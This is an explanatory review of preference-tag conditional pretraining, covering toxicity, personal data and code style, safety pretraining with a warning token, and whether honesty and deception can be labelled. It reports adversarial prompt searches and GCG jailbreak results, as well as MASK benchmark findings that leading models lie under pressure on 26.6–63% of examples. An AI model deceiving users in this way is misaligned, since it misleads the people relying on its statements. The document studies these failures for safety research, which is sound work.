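# Can preference tags teach language models more than avoiding toxicity?

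## What is a preference tag, and how does a model learn from it?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by *pretraining*, which means splitting a very large body of text into tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusting the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. To generate text, they draw a token from the predicted probabilities, append it, and repeat. Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, as do some of its faults, because the objective favours imitating whatever the text contains, including insults and leaked phone numbers.

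A preference tag is a token or short label that developers attach to a passage of training text to record how it scored on some preference, such as "good" for a civil sentence and "bad" for an abusive one. In *conditional training*, the model trains on the tagged text in the ordinary way, and users then prompt it with the "good" tag. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on abusive language, personal data and code style, and it worked on all three. Whether it can also teach honesty, non-deception, corrigibility and how agents should behave depends largely on what a tag can convey.

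### Control codes

The idea is older than its use for preferences. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Ficler and Goldberg in 2017. The best-known early system is *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), a model of 1.63 billion parameters trained on 140 GB of text. Every sequence in that text began with a *control code* for its origin, such as Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a horror story under one code and a positive review of a kitchen knife under another.

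A prompt could also combine codes. Given a review code and a rating of 5.0, CTRL generated praise for a hair product, and with a rating of 1.0 it generated a complaint about a flimsy phone case. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used CTRL as a baseline, with high and low ratings as the codes for positive and negative sentiment. These ratings were the closest CTRL came to a preference tag, and they needed no extra labeling because customers had already written them. For most preferences, the text comes with no such label, so developers have to compute one.

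### From score to tag

Korbak and colleagues first split each document into *segments*, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. Earlier work had mostly tagged whole documents, but they found that tagging segments worked substantially better. A *labeller* then gives each segment a *scalar score*, a single number for how well it satisfies the preference. The labeller can be a classifier, a set of rules, or a model trained on human judgements. For toxicity, they used Detoxify, a classifier of online comments, and the score is minus the probability that a sentence is toxic. For personal data, Scrubadub searches for details such as email addresses, phone numbers and names, and the score is minus the number of matches per character. For code style, a style checker finds breaches of PEP8, the Python style guide, and the score is minus the number of breaches per character.

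Segments that score at or above a threshold, t, get the good tag, and all others get the bad one. For personal data and code, t is zero, so one hit is enough to make a segment bad. The listed toxicity threshold is 0.00056, which must refer to the probability of toxicity, because the scores themselves are never positive. On that reading, a sentence passes only if the classifier's estimated probability of toxicity is below about one in 1,800. Korbak and colleagues picked their thresholds by training models at several settings and comparing the text the models produced, not by applying a standard of civility.

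### The training objective

For a document of n segments, training maximises

log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

summed over all documents. Here xᵢ is the i-th segment, itself a string of tokens; cᵢ is the tag in front of it; and p is the probability that the model assigns to the whole tagged sequence. The chain rule of probability splits this into a sum over segments:

Σᵢ [ log p(cᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁) + log p(xᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁, cᵢ) ]

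The left-hand term trains the model to predict a tag from the text before it. The right-hand term trains it to predict a segment from the earlier text and the segment's own tag. Neither term includes the score, so the model learns to predict both good and bad segments, each under its own tag, with no reward for the good ones or penalty for the bad ones.

Take an invented document of three sentences, with invented toxicity probabilities and the threshold above:

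| Sentence | Probability of toxicity | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| The council will vote on the bus route in March. | 0.0002 | good |
| Only a moron would support it. | 0.97 | bad |
| The route would cost two million pounds a year. | 0.0001 | good |

The model trains on one string made up of the good tag, the first sentence, the bad tag, the second sentence, the good tag, and the third sentence. The update on the word "moron" makes that word more likely in a sentence that opens with the bad tag. Over millions of documents, insults often appear after the bad tag and almost never after the good one, so the model's predictions under the two tags become more different. The third sentence also gives the model an example of a civil sentence that follows an insult.

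Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved their measure of general ability. They suspect this helped because untagged text would otherwise be unlike the model's training data.

To generate prose, they start the model with the marker that opens a new document, followed by the good tag. They also set the probability of both tag tokens to zero throughout. The left-hand term of the objective trains the model to predict tags as well as words, so after a sentence about a bitter council meeting it might otherwise produce the bad tag and then a matching insult. With no further tags, the opening tag has to influence the whole passage, although in training each tag applied to a single sentence. The objective doesn't guarantee that the tag's influence lasts that long, so this has to be tested by experiment. For code, they block only the bad tag, let the good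 tag appear before each new line, and delete it afterwards.

### What the tag changes

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a segment x under the good tag:

p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

On the right, p(x) is the probability of the segment with tags ignored, p(good | x) is the probability that the labeller passes it, and p(good) is the share of all segments that pass. With a fixed labeller and threshold, p(good | x) is either one or zero. If nine-tenths of segments pass, the tag makes every passing segment 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as probable and reduces the probability of every failing one to zero. In a real document, these terms depend on the preceding text. After a run of insults, p(good) might be 0.2, and the tag would then make a civil reply five times as probable.

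The tag reweights text that the model has already learned to predict. It adds no new kind of text, because p(x | good) is zero wherever p(x) is zero. A trained network only approximates these probabilities, so some bad text still gets through. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a source label, the model has to infer the source from context and average its predictions over the likely sources, so a few Reddit-like sentences shift its predictions towards Reddit. A label makes this inference unnecessary, and a "good" tag does the same for a corpus that mixes civil and abusive writing.

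The formula also shows that a tag doesn't change the relative probability of two sentences that both pass. Under a toxicity tag, a polite truth and a polite falsehood both become 1.11 times as likely, so the model is no more likely than before to choose the truth over the falsehood. The overall share of true statements can rise only if abuse and falsehood happen to go together in the corpus. "Good" means only that a sentence passed Detoxify at this threshold, so the label includes Detoxify's mistakes.

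Keskar and colleagues ran into the same limit when they used Bayes' rule, p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c), to work backwards from a sentence to the control code that best accounts for it. For "Global warming is a lie." the leading candidates were Reddit's forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories, and science. Without the full stop, a forum for simple explanations came first. Keskar and colleagues warn that the model has no notion of true or false, or of right or wrong, and learns only correlations between text and its source. The same warning applies to preference tags, which teach a model only correlations between text and the labeller's verdict.

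### One bit, a grade, or several scores

People tend to use the word "scalar" for three quite different kinds of label. The tags of Korbak and colleagues carry one bit. Their labeller computes a fine-grained score, but the tag records only which side of a threshold the score falls on, so a sentence with a toxicity probability of 0.001 gets the same tag as one with 0.97.

A graded tag preserves some of the ranking among documents. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to give each document an overall score from 1 to 5, and put one of five labels, from low to high, in front of it. They wanted to improve mathematics and coding skills, but the method would suit any preference that comes in degrees.

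Keeping several scores separate is different from combining them into one. The judge in that experiment rates writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency, and the five ratings are then combined into one overall score. An elegant document with errors can therefore get the same label as a clumsy document that is accurate. A developer who wants accuracy in particular has to keep its score separate. Castillo and colleagues go much further and replace the good/bad pair with 844 features, each of which they can mark as present, mark as absent, or leave out.

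Scores can come from a *preference model*, which is trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) gives the usual training rule, in which the probability that people prefer x₁ to x₂ is σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where r is the score and σ maps any number to a value between zero and one. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale has no natural zero or cutoff. Cui and colleagues faced this problem when they scored small datasets by comparison. Each document took part in seven pairwise contests, a statistical model turned the results into continuous scores, and the researchers then sorted the scores into five levels by hand.

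### Filtering and reinforcement learning

A developer with a labeller could delete the bad text instead of tagging it. Korbak and colleagues compare tagging with a filter that removes documents whose average score is below the threshold. If the developer filtered segment by segment with the same threshold, and had unlimited data, filtering and tagging would target the same distribution, p(x | good). But a tagged model also trains on the bad passages, so it learns their facts, their grammar, and whatever distinguishes them from the good ones.

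That can be a drawback. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter data so that a model never acquires a capability, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous. A tag would be useless for that purpose. But they also cite earlier findings that models pretrained on less toxic text become worse at recognising toxicity. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report a similarly surprising result in *Safety Pretraining*. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model only on documents with the best safety rating, harmful requests succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on everything. They suggest that a model with no exposure to unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is a single comparison, made after extra training on school mathematics, so it shows that filtering can backfire, but not that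 it usually does.

Whereas Korbak and colleagues supply the tag as a condition, Maini and colleagues have the model predict it. They scatter copies of a single warning token through unsafe passages and leave safe ones untagged. At each step of generation, the model considers several continuations, and the procedure drops the half most likely to be followed by the warning token.

Reinforcement learning starts from the same kind of score and applies it elsewhere. The model writes responses, a preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model p₀. Korbak shows that the ideal result is

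p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This too is a reweighting of text the model could already produce, and for yes-or-no preferences the resemblance is exact. Korbak's example is a dialogue system that must never curse. The factor exp(r(x)/β) gives way to one that equals one for clean text and zero for text with a curse, and the result is the formula for the good tag.

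With graded scores, reinforcement learning and training on tags give different results. As the penalty weight β shrinks, reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the highest-scoring texts, and with no penalty the optimal model produces only the single best one. Korbak points out that this would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. A binary tag cannot have this effect, because it raises the probability of any segment by at most a factor of 1/p(good). For the same reason, it does not push the model to score higher than the threshold. Reinforcement learning also scores the model's own text, so it can correct errors that no human author made, whereas the labeller for a tag scores a fixed corpus once, before training starts.

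### The targets beyond toxicity

*Honesty* means not asserting what one believes to be false. It differs from *accuracy*, which means asserting what is true. A student who repeats a textbook's mistake in good faith is honest but inaccurate.

*Deception* means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Both false and true statements can deceive. For example, a seller might truthfully say that a car passed its inspection but not mention that it crashed afterwards.

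*Corrigibility* is a disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by legitimate overseers, without resisting or manipulating them.

*Agentic behaviour* is how an agent acts over a series of steps, such as searching files, running code or sending messages, whose results affect later steps. A *trajectory* is the full record of what the agent observed and did in one task.

By Bayes' rule, a tag can carry no more information about a property than the labeller detects. A style checker can detect an overlong line of code from the line alone, but other properties are harder to detect. Judging honesty requires knowing what the speaker believes, and judging deception requires knowing their purpose. Corrigibility depends on what a system would do in situations that may never arise, and the merit of an action often depends on later steps.

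## What have tags achieved on toxicity, personal data and code style?

Korbak and colleagues compared several ways of using a score in pretraining, testing them on toxicity, personal data and code style. Their models were small even for 2023, with 124 million parameters each, the same as the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019. Each model trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the recommended amount for that size under the scaling laws of the time. The prose came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books and papers, and the code came from 1.5 million Python files on GitHub.

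### Five ways to use a score

The experiments compared standard training, which ignores the score, with conditional training, document filtering and three other objectives. *Unlikelihood training* raises the probability of each token in a good segment and lowers it in a bad one. *Reward-weighted regression* keeps the standard objective but multiplies each segment's contribution by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score and β is a constant, so the model learns more from text that scores well. *Advantage-weighted regression* does the same but first subtracts a running prediction of the score from R.

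Each model then wrote 4,096 passages of up to 128 tokens. The tagged model was prompted with only the good tag, and the others had no prompt. The researchers ran the labeller over these passages and averaged the penalties. To check general ability, they took passages from GPT-3, a model more than a thousand times larger, and measured how much lower a probability each small model assigned to them than GPT-3 did. A large gap suggests a weaker model, although the measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was.

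The average probability of toxicity was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with conditional training. The worst passages also became less toxic, and the toxicity score was still falling when training ended. Of the five methods, only conditional training was among the best on all three targets at trading off the labeller's score against closeness to GPT-3.

Filtering kept roughly the best-scoring quarter of the documents and repeated them about four times to reach the same amount of training text. It scored better than tagging on code style, but on both code style and personal data it moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method. It also did better than tagging on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with test cases. All the feedback methods tended to fall behind standard training there, and only filtering caught up, when each model had a hundred attempts per problem.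 On tests of language understanding, the tagged model matched the standard one or came closest to it.

The two regression methods barely improved on standard training, and the weights help explain why. For toxicity, R runs from −1 to 0, and the chosen β for reward-weighted regression was 1. A sentence that is certainly toxic therefore gets a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37, so the model still learns to imitate it, but more slowly. For personal data, β was 10 and R is minus the number of matches per character. A sentence with one match in 50 characters gets a weight of 0.998, almost the same as in standard training. Unlikelihood training cut toxicity sharply but did little for the other two targets.

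The tagged model's success on toxicity is partly due to a very strict threshold, which gave only about 5% of sentences the good tag. By the formula in the previous section, the tag then makes a passing sentence up to 20 times as probable, so the model writes like the least toxic 5% of its corpus. Its vocabulary became somewhat less varied, but its text didn't collapse into repetition. Most sentences with the bad tag were harmless, which affects what the model writes when given that tag.

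A more serious weakness is that the same tools labelled the training data and graded the results. Detoxify is a 124-million-parameter model, and any insult it misses counts as civil in both the training text and the evaluation. The fall from 0.0141 to 0.0011 therefore shows that the model learned to write text that Detoxify rates as less toxic, but human readers might have found a smaller improvement.

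The tool's definition matters even more for personal data. The names that Scrubadub flags include those of places and organisations, so a sentence about Paris or the United Nations could get the same tag as one containing a leaked home address. Some of the improvement may come from the model mentioning fewer named things, which is not the same as protecting privacy. Of the three, code style has the measure that best matches its aim, which is almost entirely to follow the rules that a style checker enforces.

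### Prompts from an adversary

Text that a model writes without a prompt is weak evidence of how it responds to provocation, so Korbak and colleagues had another model, InstructGPT, search for prompts that would draw out bad text. They started with a pool of adversarial prompts and scored each one by the labeller's average penalty over 512 responses. They drew four prompts from the pool, favouring the most effective, and showed them to InstructGPT as examples for writing 20 more. They repeated this for ten rounds, and ran the whole search ten times for each model and target.

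After ten rounds, the tagged model's average penalty on toxicity and personal data was up to ten times lower than the standard model's. But the penalties rose from round to round for every method and had not leveled off by the tenth. Korbak and colleagues concluded that an adversary could still exploit all of these models. Unlikelihood training held up much better than tagging against toxic prompts.

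The most effective individual prompts reveal more about the weakness than the averages do. These are the highest average penalties that a prompt drew from each model:

| Target | Standard training | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (probability) | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data (matches per character) | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style (breaches per character) | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On personal data, the tagged model did worse on its worst prompt, a list of five invented email addresses, than the standard model did on its own worst prompt. The code figures are harder to interpret because the grader scored the prompt together with the response, so a badly styled prompt raised the penalty by itself.

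The email list probably worked because the researchers put the good tag before the adversary's prompt. In training, the good tag had almost never come before an email address, so this combination was unlike the training data. Five addresses in a row also make a sixth very likely, and a single tag at the start has to outweigh them.

### Tagging late

A developer might prefer to pretrain a model normally and add tags only near the end, since this requires labelling much less text. Korbak and colleagues tested this approach by switching normally trained models to the feedback objectives after 50% or 90% of the training data.

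On personal data, the model trained with tags from the start finished at 0.0013 matches per character, or roughly one match every 770 characters. Switching to tags halfway, with about 1.6 billion tokens left, gave 0.0018, and switching at 90%, with about 330 million left, gave 0.0023. (The paper's text gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last switch, but this is a slip, since its description of the experiment gives 300 million and its charts 330 million.) The paper describes early training as two to three times as effective as the shortest switch, though these final scores differ by a factor of only about 1.8. The early-tagged model also held up better under attack, as the search needed ten rounds to bring it to the penalty that a late-tagged model reached after one.

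Korbak and colleagues argue that learning good behaviour from the start is easier than unlearning bad behaviour. That may be right, but adding tags late has a separate drawback, because the tags are tokens the model has never seen. Both its scores and its general ability dropped for about the first 100 million tokens after the switch, nearly a third of the 330 million tokens of tagged training. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, the usual way to train on human preferences, because the researchers couldn't get competitive results with it. Their experiments show that early tagging beats late tagging on small models, but they don't show how it compares with well-tuned reinforcement learning.

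### Larger models

At about the same time, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA tested toxicity labels on much larger models. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), they trained models of 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters on up to 150 million samples of 2,000 tokens each. They scored every sample with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They labelled samples scoring 0.5 or above as toxic and those below 0.1 as non-toxic, and left the rest unlabelled.

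The researchers compared two forms of label, a toxicity score written as text, such as "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5", and a short sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They put the sentence in front of 90% of the toxic samples and 90% of the non-toxic ones, which left about 65% of all samples unlabelled. They then gave each model around 100,000 opening phrases, generated 25 continuations of each, and counted how often at least one continuation was toxic.

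Averaged over the 357-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models, the sentence label reduced this rate by 61%, to 0.14. The numeric label reduced it by 54%, and a filter that replaced toxic samples with milder ones reduced it by 17%. At 8.3 billion parameters, the sentence label reduced it by 69.5% and the filter by 19.6%, so the advantage of labels over filtering did not shrink as models grew, at least up to that size. Accuracy on standard language tasks stayed about the same.

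Nearly all of the benefit depended on using the label at generation time. Without the non-toxic sentence in the prompt, the reduction was only about 7%, which was 54 percentage points smaller than with it. Pretraining on labelled text had taught the model to write civilly when prompted, but had hardly changed what it wrote by default.

In one of their smaller experiments, they replaced the two numeric labels with the classifier's raw score to two decimal places, so a sample might begin with 0.01 or 0.67. In the smallest configuration, this cut the rate of toxic continuations by only 7%, compared with 36% for the two-valued version. A plausible reason is that the raw scores spread the same examples over dozens of labels, so the model saw each label less often and had to learn that 0.66 and 0.67 mean nearly the same thing.

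How much filtering harms a model's ability to recognise abuse may depend on how developers filter. When Prabhumoye and colleagues deleted toxic documents, the model did 8% worse at detecting offensive language. When they replaced toxic samples with an equal number of non-toxic ones, it did slightly better than the baseline.

As in the smaller study, one classifier, Perspective, both labelled the training text and graded the output. Prabhumoye and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation of 0.97 between Perspective's scores and human ratings of toxicity, which makes this circularity less worrying on average. But they also cite evidence that Perspective is biased against marginalised communities, and a model trained on its labels can pick up the same bias.

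Google used toxicity tokens in PaLM 2, a commercial language model from 2023. Korbak and colleagues describe the results as good and note that only a fraction of the pretraining data carried the tokens, which fits NVIDIA's finding that labels can work when most samples have none. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, also reviews how other developers prepared their data. According to that review, Google used Perspective API to identify toxic text but didn't report the unit of text, the threshold, or enough about the tokens for anyone to reproduce the method. PaLM 2 shows that a large developer considered tags practical, but outsiders can't check how much effect they had.

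A newer experiment addresses the weakness that the email prompt exposed. Castillo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, counting repeats, and fed its labels through a separate encoder that the text can't alter. They steered the model towards general concepts, not toxicity in particular, and then had an automated attacker add text to the prompt to undo the steering. The model kept 92% of its original score for the concept, compared with 26% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a conventional model steered by a written instruction. An attacker with direct access to the model's internals could still remove most of the steering.

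### A warning token in a larger package

The experiments described so far tested labels mostly on their own. Maini and colleagues combined a tag with several changes to the training data and measured whether models would comply with harmful requests. This test covers more than toxic language, since polite, fluent instructions for fraud also count as a failure.

Their labeller gives each text a safety score from 0 (harmless) to 5. They first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages. They then scored the full corpus with both a 7-billion-parameter language model and a small classifier trained on 10,000 examples, and kept the higher score, accepting some false alarms in order to miss less unsafe text. They inserted the warning token at 5% of the positions in each unsafe passage, which worked better than 3% or 10%. They call the search that avoids the token during generation SafeBeam.

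They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models this way. Straight after pretraining, harmful prompts succeeded 44% of the time against the standard model and 11% against the safety-pretrained one. Chat training with examples of refusals then made all the models look similarly safe. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. This weakened the refusals that the standard model had learned in chat training, and its attack success rate nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%. The rate for the model trained with the full package was about 8.4%.

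The fall from 38.8% to 8.4% belongs to the whole package, however. The ablations, which add one component at a time, make it possible to estimate the tag's share:

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| With unsafe text rewritten in a safer context | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts added | 20.0% |
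| With the warning token added | about 8% |

With 8.4% as the final figure, the failure rate fell by 30.4 percentage points in total. The three data changes account for 18.8 of those points and the tag for 11.6, or about 38% of the fall. The tag looks stronger in relative terms because it removed 58% of the failures that remained after the data changes, which together had removed 48% of the original failures.

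This estimate could be too high or too low. The tag came last in the ablation, and it might have had a larger or smaller effect on raw web text. Models with the tag also saw some tagged examples during chat training, which the other models did not. The description of the ablation omits how the model generated its answers. If the final figure depends on SafeBeam, it reflects the combined effect of the tag and the search, and the tag might have a much smaller effect under ordinary sampling.

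Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the token only during chat training, and attacks on this model succeeded about 30% of the time after the mathematics training. The researchers present the gap between 30% and 8% as evidence for tagging early. But they say the late-tagged model had "standard pretraining", which suggests that it also lacked the rewritten texts, refusals and moral education. If so, the gap reflects the missing data as well as the timing. It would be fairer to compare the late-tagged model's 30% with 38.8%, which is a modest reduction of about nine points.

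The evaluation avoids one weakness of the toxicity studies by using a judge separate from the safety labeller to decide whether the model had complied. The harmful requests came from four public benchmarks. The package didn't clearly lower scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### When to begin

Several members of the same team later tested timing more carefully in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), again using 1.7-billion-parameter models and 600 billion tokens. They introduced the package at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never, and trained on safe text alone until then.

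The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, which doesn't use the warning token, models usually did best when the package began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After training on mathematics, starting at 0% or 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, which relies on the token, starting at 0% gave the lowest attack success rate at all three stages. The SafeBeam results are better evidence about tags, and they agree with the earlier finding that tags work better when a model sees them throughout pretraining.

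The models' internal representations are consistent with this. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier to tell safe from unsafe text using only the activations in a model's final layer, and it did best on models that had seen the warning token from the start. Sam and colleagues suggest that longer training makes the link between the token and unsafe content more reliable, which gives SafeBeam better estimates. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

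The exception is GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts it until the model is more likely to comply. Models using SafeBeam resisted it considerably better when the package had started at 20% or 60% than when it had started at 0%. An early start also made these models refuse slightly more harmless requests, although their remaining answers were more helpful. A developer who expects deliberate attacks might therefore choose a later start than one who mainly worries about ordinary use.

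Timing is also hard to separate from quantity, because a model that starts earlier sees more of the added data. Sam and colleagues reply that more data didn't consistently make models safer, which is true of their results with ordinary sampling. But with SafeBeam, the model that started earliest saw the most tagged text and also did best, except under the GCG attack, so either timing or quantity could be responsible.

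### What the successful targets have in common

For all of these targets, developers had a labeller that was practical to run over a whole corpus. A style checker needs almost no computing, and Korbak and colleagues argue that even a neural classifier needs little compared with pretraining, because it can be much smaller than the model being trained. More ambitious labels require more computing. For the broader notion of safety, Maini and colleagues used a labeller four times the size of the model they were training. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling a full corpus with their detailed features, without repeating any data, would take around half as much computing as pretraining.

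Examples were also plentiful. A model needs many of them because it learns what a tag means from the passages that follow it. Only about 4% of NVIDIA's samples scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, but a training run of 150 million samples still included more than five million labelled toxic. Names, places and untidy code are even more common. To ensure enough examples, Castillo and colleagues discarded any feature that appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 segments.

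Finally, the evidence for each label is in the text, usually within a short segment. A reader can recognise an insult or a phone number from one sentence, without knowing who wrote it or what happened next. NVIDIA's samples were much longer, but the abuse was still visible in the text. Harmful instructions can also be recognised from the text, although it can take a paragraph to see their purpose.

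Code style is a partial exception, because whether a line breaks the rules can depend on the lines before it. For instance, PEP8 specifies two blank lines before a top-level function, so the same opening line can break the rule in one file but not in another. This caused little trouble because the earlier lines were in the same file, so the style checker could use them and the model had usually just processed them.

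## Can honesty and deception be scored from text?

Unlike an insult, a lie can look just like an honest sentence, because the page seldom records what the speaker believes. Take the sentence "The water is safe to drink." in six invented settings:

| Setting | What the sentence is |
|---|---|
| An official who has seen tests showing lead tells it to residents | A lie |
| An official trusts a test that later proves faulty | An honest error |
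| An official wrongly thinks the water is contaminated but says it anyway | A lie that happens to be true |
| A newspaper prints an official's words in quotation marks | An accurate quotation |
| A poisoner in a novel says it to a guest | Fiction |
| A leaflet lists it among the things officials say in a cover-up | A warning about lying |

A labeller that sees only the sentence has to give all six the same tag. Letting it read the whole document would help with the newspaper, the novel and the leaflet, because the surrounding text usually shows who is speaking and to whom. It would not separate the three officials unless the document recorded what each believed. Checking the facts can't replace knowing their beliefs, since a fact-checker would fail the official who trusted a faulty test and pass the one who lied but happened to be right.

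### Asking for the belief first

When the speaker is a language model, researchers can ask what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise. The paper defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. It measures accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts.

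Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A human-written pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the answer without ordering it to lie. The researchers then ask the question neutrally three times to establish what the model believes, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions to check that the answers are consistent. Another language model identifies the answer in each response, and a program compares them. If the answer under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. Evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs go into a separate category.

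Among the leading models of early 2025, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. No model was explicitly honest in even half of the examples. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples in a single run. Over ten runs, it lied at least once on 63.0% of them.

Across 27 models, the ones trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more (−0.60 between compute and honesty). The second result is partly due to small models having no settled belief to contradict. A Llama model with one billion parameters lied in 13.1% of cases but was honest in only 13.9%. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples without a belief, the negative correlation weakened but did not disappear.

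The automated pipeline agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a 150-example check, but it covers only part of what deception means. Intent is built into the scenarios and not tested separately, and a model that misleads by omission counts as evasive, as the researchers acknowledge in a forum post also titled *The MASK Benchmark*. The car seller who keeps quiet about a crash would not count as a liar. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, cite MASK as an example of a deception benchmark, using "deception" in the narrower sense of stating a known falsehood under pressure.

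These methods don't work for web text, because nobody can put neutral questions to the person who wrote a forum post in 2009, or repeat them to check for consistency. The corpus contains the statement, and a well-informed labeller may know the truth, but the corpus doesn't record what the writer believed. Court evidence, leaked messages and confessions can reveal this for a few writers, most of them people whose deceit became known.

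### Dearnaley's case for labelling human deceit

Dearnaley (2023) argues in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* that the labelling task is easier than it looks. Responding to the results of Korbak and colleagues, he proposes tagging sentences in which the writer is being deceitful or recommending deceit, but not those that warn about it.

Dearnaley argued that labelling deceit in pretraining data is much easier than catching a superintelligent system that is trying to hide its deceit. The labeller only has to catch humans who wrote before the classifier existed, so they could not adapt to it, and most had no interest in evading it. He thought that GPT-4 could probably learn to do this well, and that developers could then train a cheaper model to copy its judgements. They could also have a cheap classifier pick out suspicious sentences for an expensive one to check.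 He advised inspecting a sample closely to see what kinds of deceit the labeller missed.

He is right that a fixed corpus cannot adapt to the labeller, but the liars who wrote parts of it had already adapted to their readers. A good way to fool a reader is to write what an honest person would write, so a lie that worked went unchallenged and may look just like honest text. Hindsight helps the labeller with some lies, since a cheerful company report reads differently to someone who knows about the later fraud trial, but it doesn't help with lies that nobody ever exposed. Inspecting a sample doesn't solve this, because inspectors can count only the lies they recognise and will underestimate how many the labeller misses. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) reports that people detect deception with about 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and tend to assume that others are truthful.

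### How accurate are deception labellers?

Automated labellers do better than people, at least on research datasets. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 classifiers of human deceit and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the texts are deceptive. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical models, but most of the studies prompted them without training them for the task. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the newest models.

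The 74.4% probably overstates how well these classifiers would do on web text. Over 40% of the reports studied fake reviews. In the most reused datasets, the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowdworkers, so a classifier could score well by learning to tell the two groups of writers apart. Only 12.46% of the reports used tasks in which researchers could verify what was true. On average, testing a classifier on a new dataset lowered its accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points, and some classifiers fell to chance when the kind of deception changed. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes an earlier study in which accuracy also varied widely, from nearly 80% on trial testimony to slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends.

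Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, came closer to testing the belief problem. They asked people to write persuasive arguments for a given statement and to report what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's own belief, whether or not it was factually true. In two of the three collections, writers reported their belief both before and after writing, in case writing had changed their minds.

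A fine-tuned classifier scored close to 0.8 on an older dataset of insincere opinions, where random guessing gives about 0.5, but scored around chance on these arguments. Language models did little better, with best scores between 0.53 and 0.57 across various prompts, apart from one prompt that scored higher by calling everything deceptive.

The models' explanations suggest why. They often treated a plausible or confident claim as an honest one, even though they were told to put the author's intention ahead of factual accuracy. One writer argued, against their own belief, that camels store water in their humps and that fat-filled humps are a common misconception. Mistral-7B, a small open model, detected no deception and credited the writer with correcting a misconception.

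These writers had nothing at stake and were arguing on request, so a fraudster might leave more signs of deception. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, are now old, and newer ones might detect more. But the larger models in the study were not much better than the smaller ones, and even a better model can't detect what a writer believes if the text contains no sign of it.

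### What a labeller's mistakes do to the tag

An invented example shows how these errors would affect training. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 sentences, of which 15,000 are blatantly deceptive and 5,000 subtly deceptive. The labeller catches 95% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones, and wrongly flags 5% of the honest sentences.

| Sentences | In the corpus | Under the good tag | Under the bad tag |
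|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 980,000 | 931,000 | 49,000 |
| Blatantly deceptive | 15,000 | 750 | 14,250 |
| Subtly deceptive | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 936,250 | 63,750 |

Deception makes up 2% of the corpus but only about 0.56% of the text under the good tag. Nearly all of the drop comes from removing blatant deception. Subtle deception falls only from 0.50% to 0.48% of the text, so its share of all deception rises from a quarter to about 86%. The labeller passes 90% of subtle lies and 95% of honest sentences, so the tag hardly changes the ratio of one to the other.

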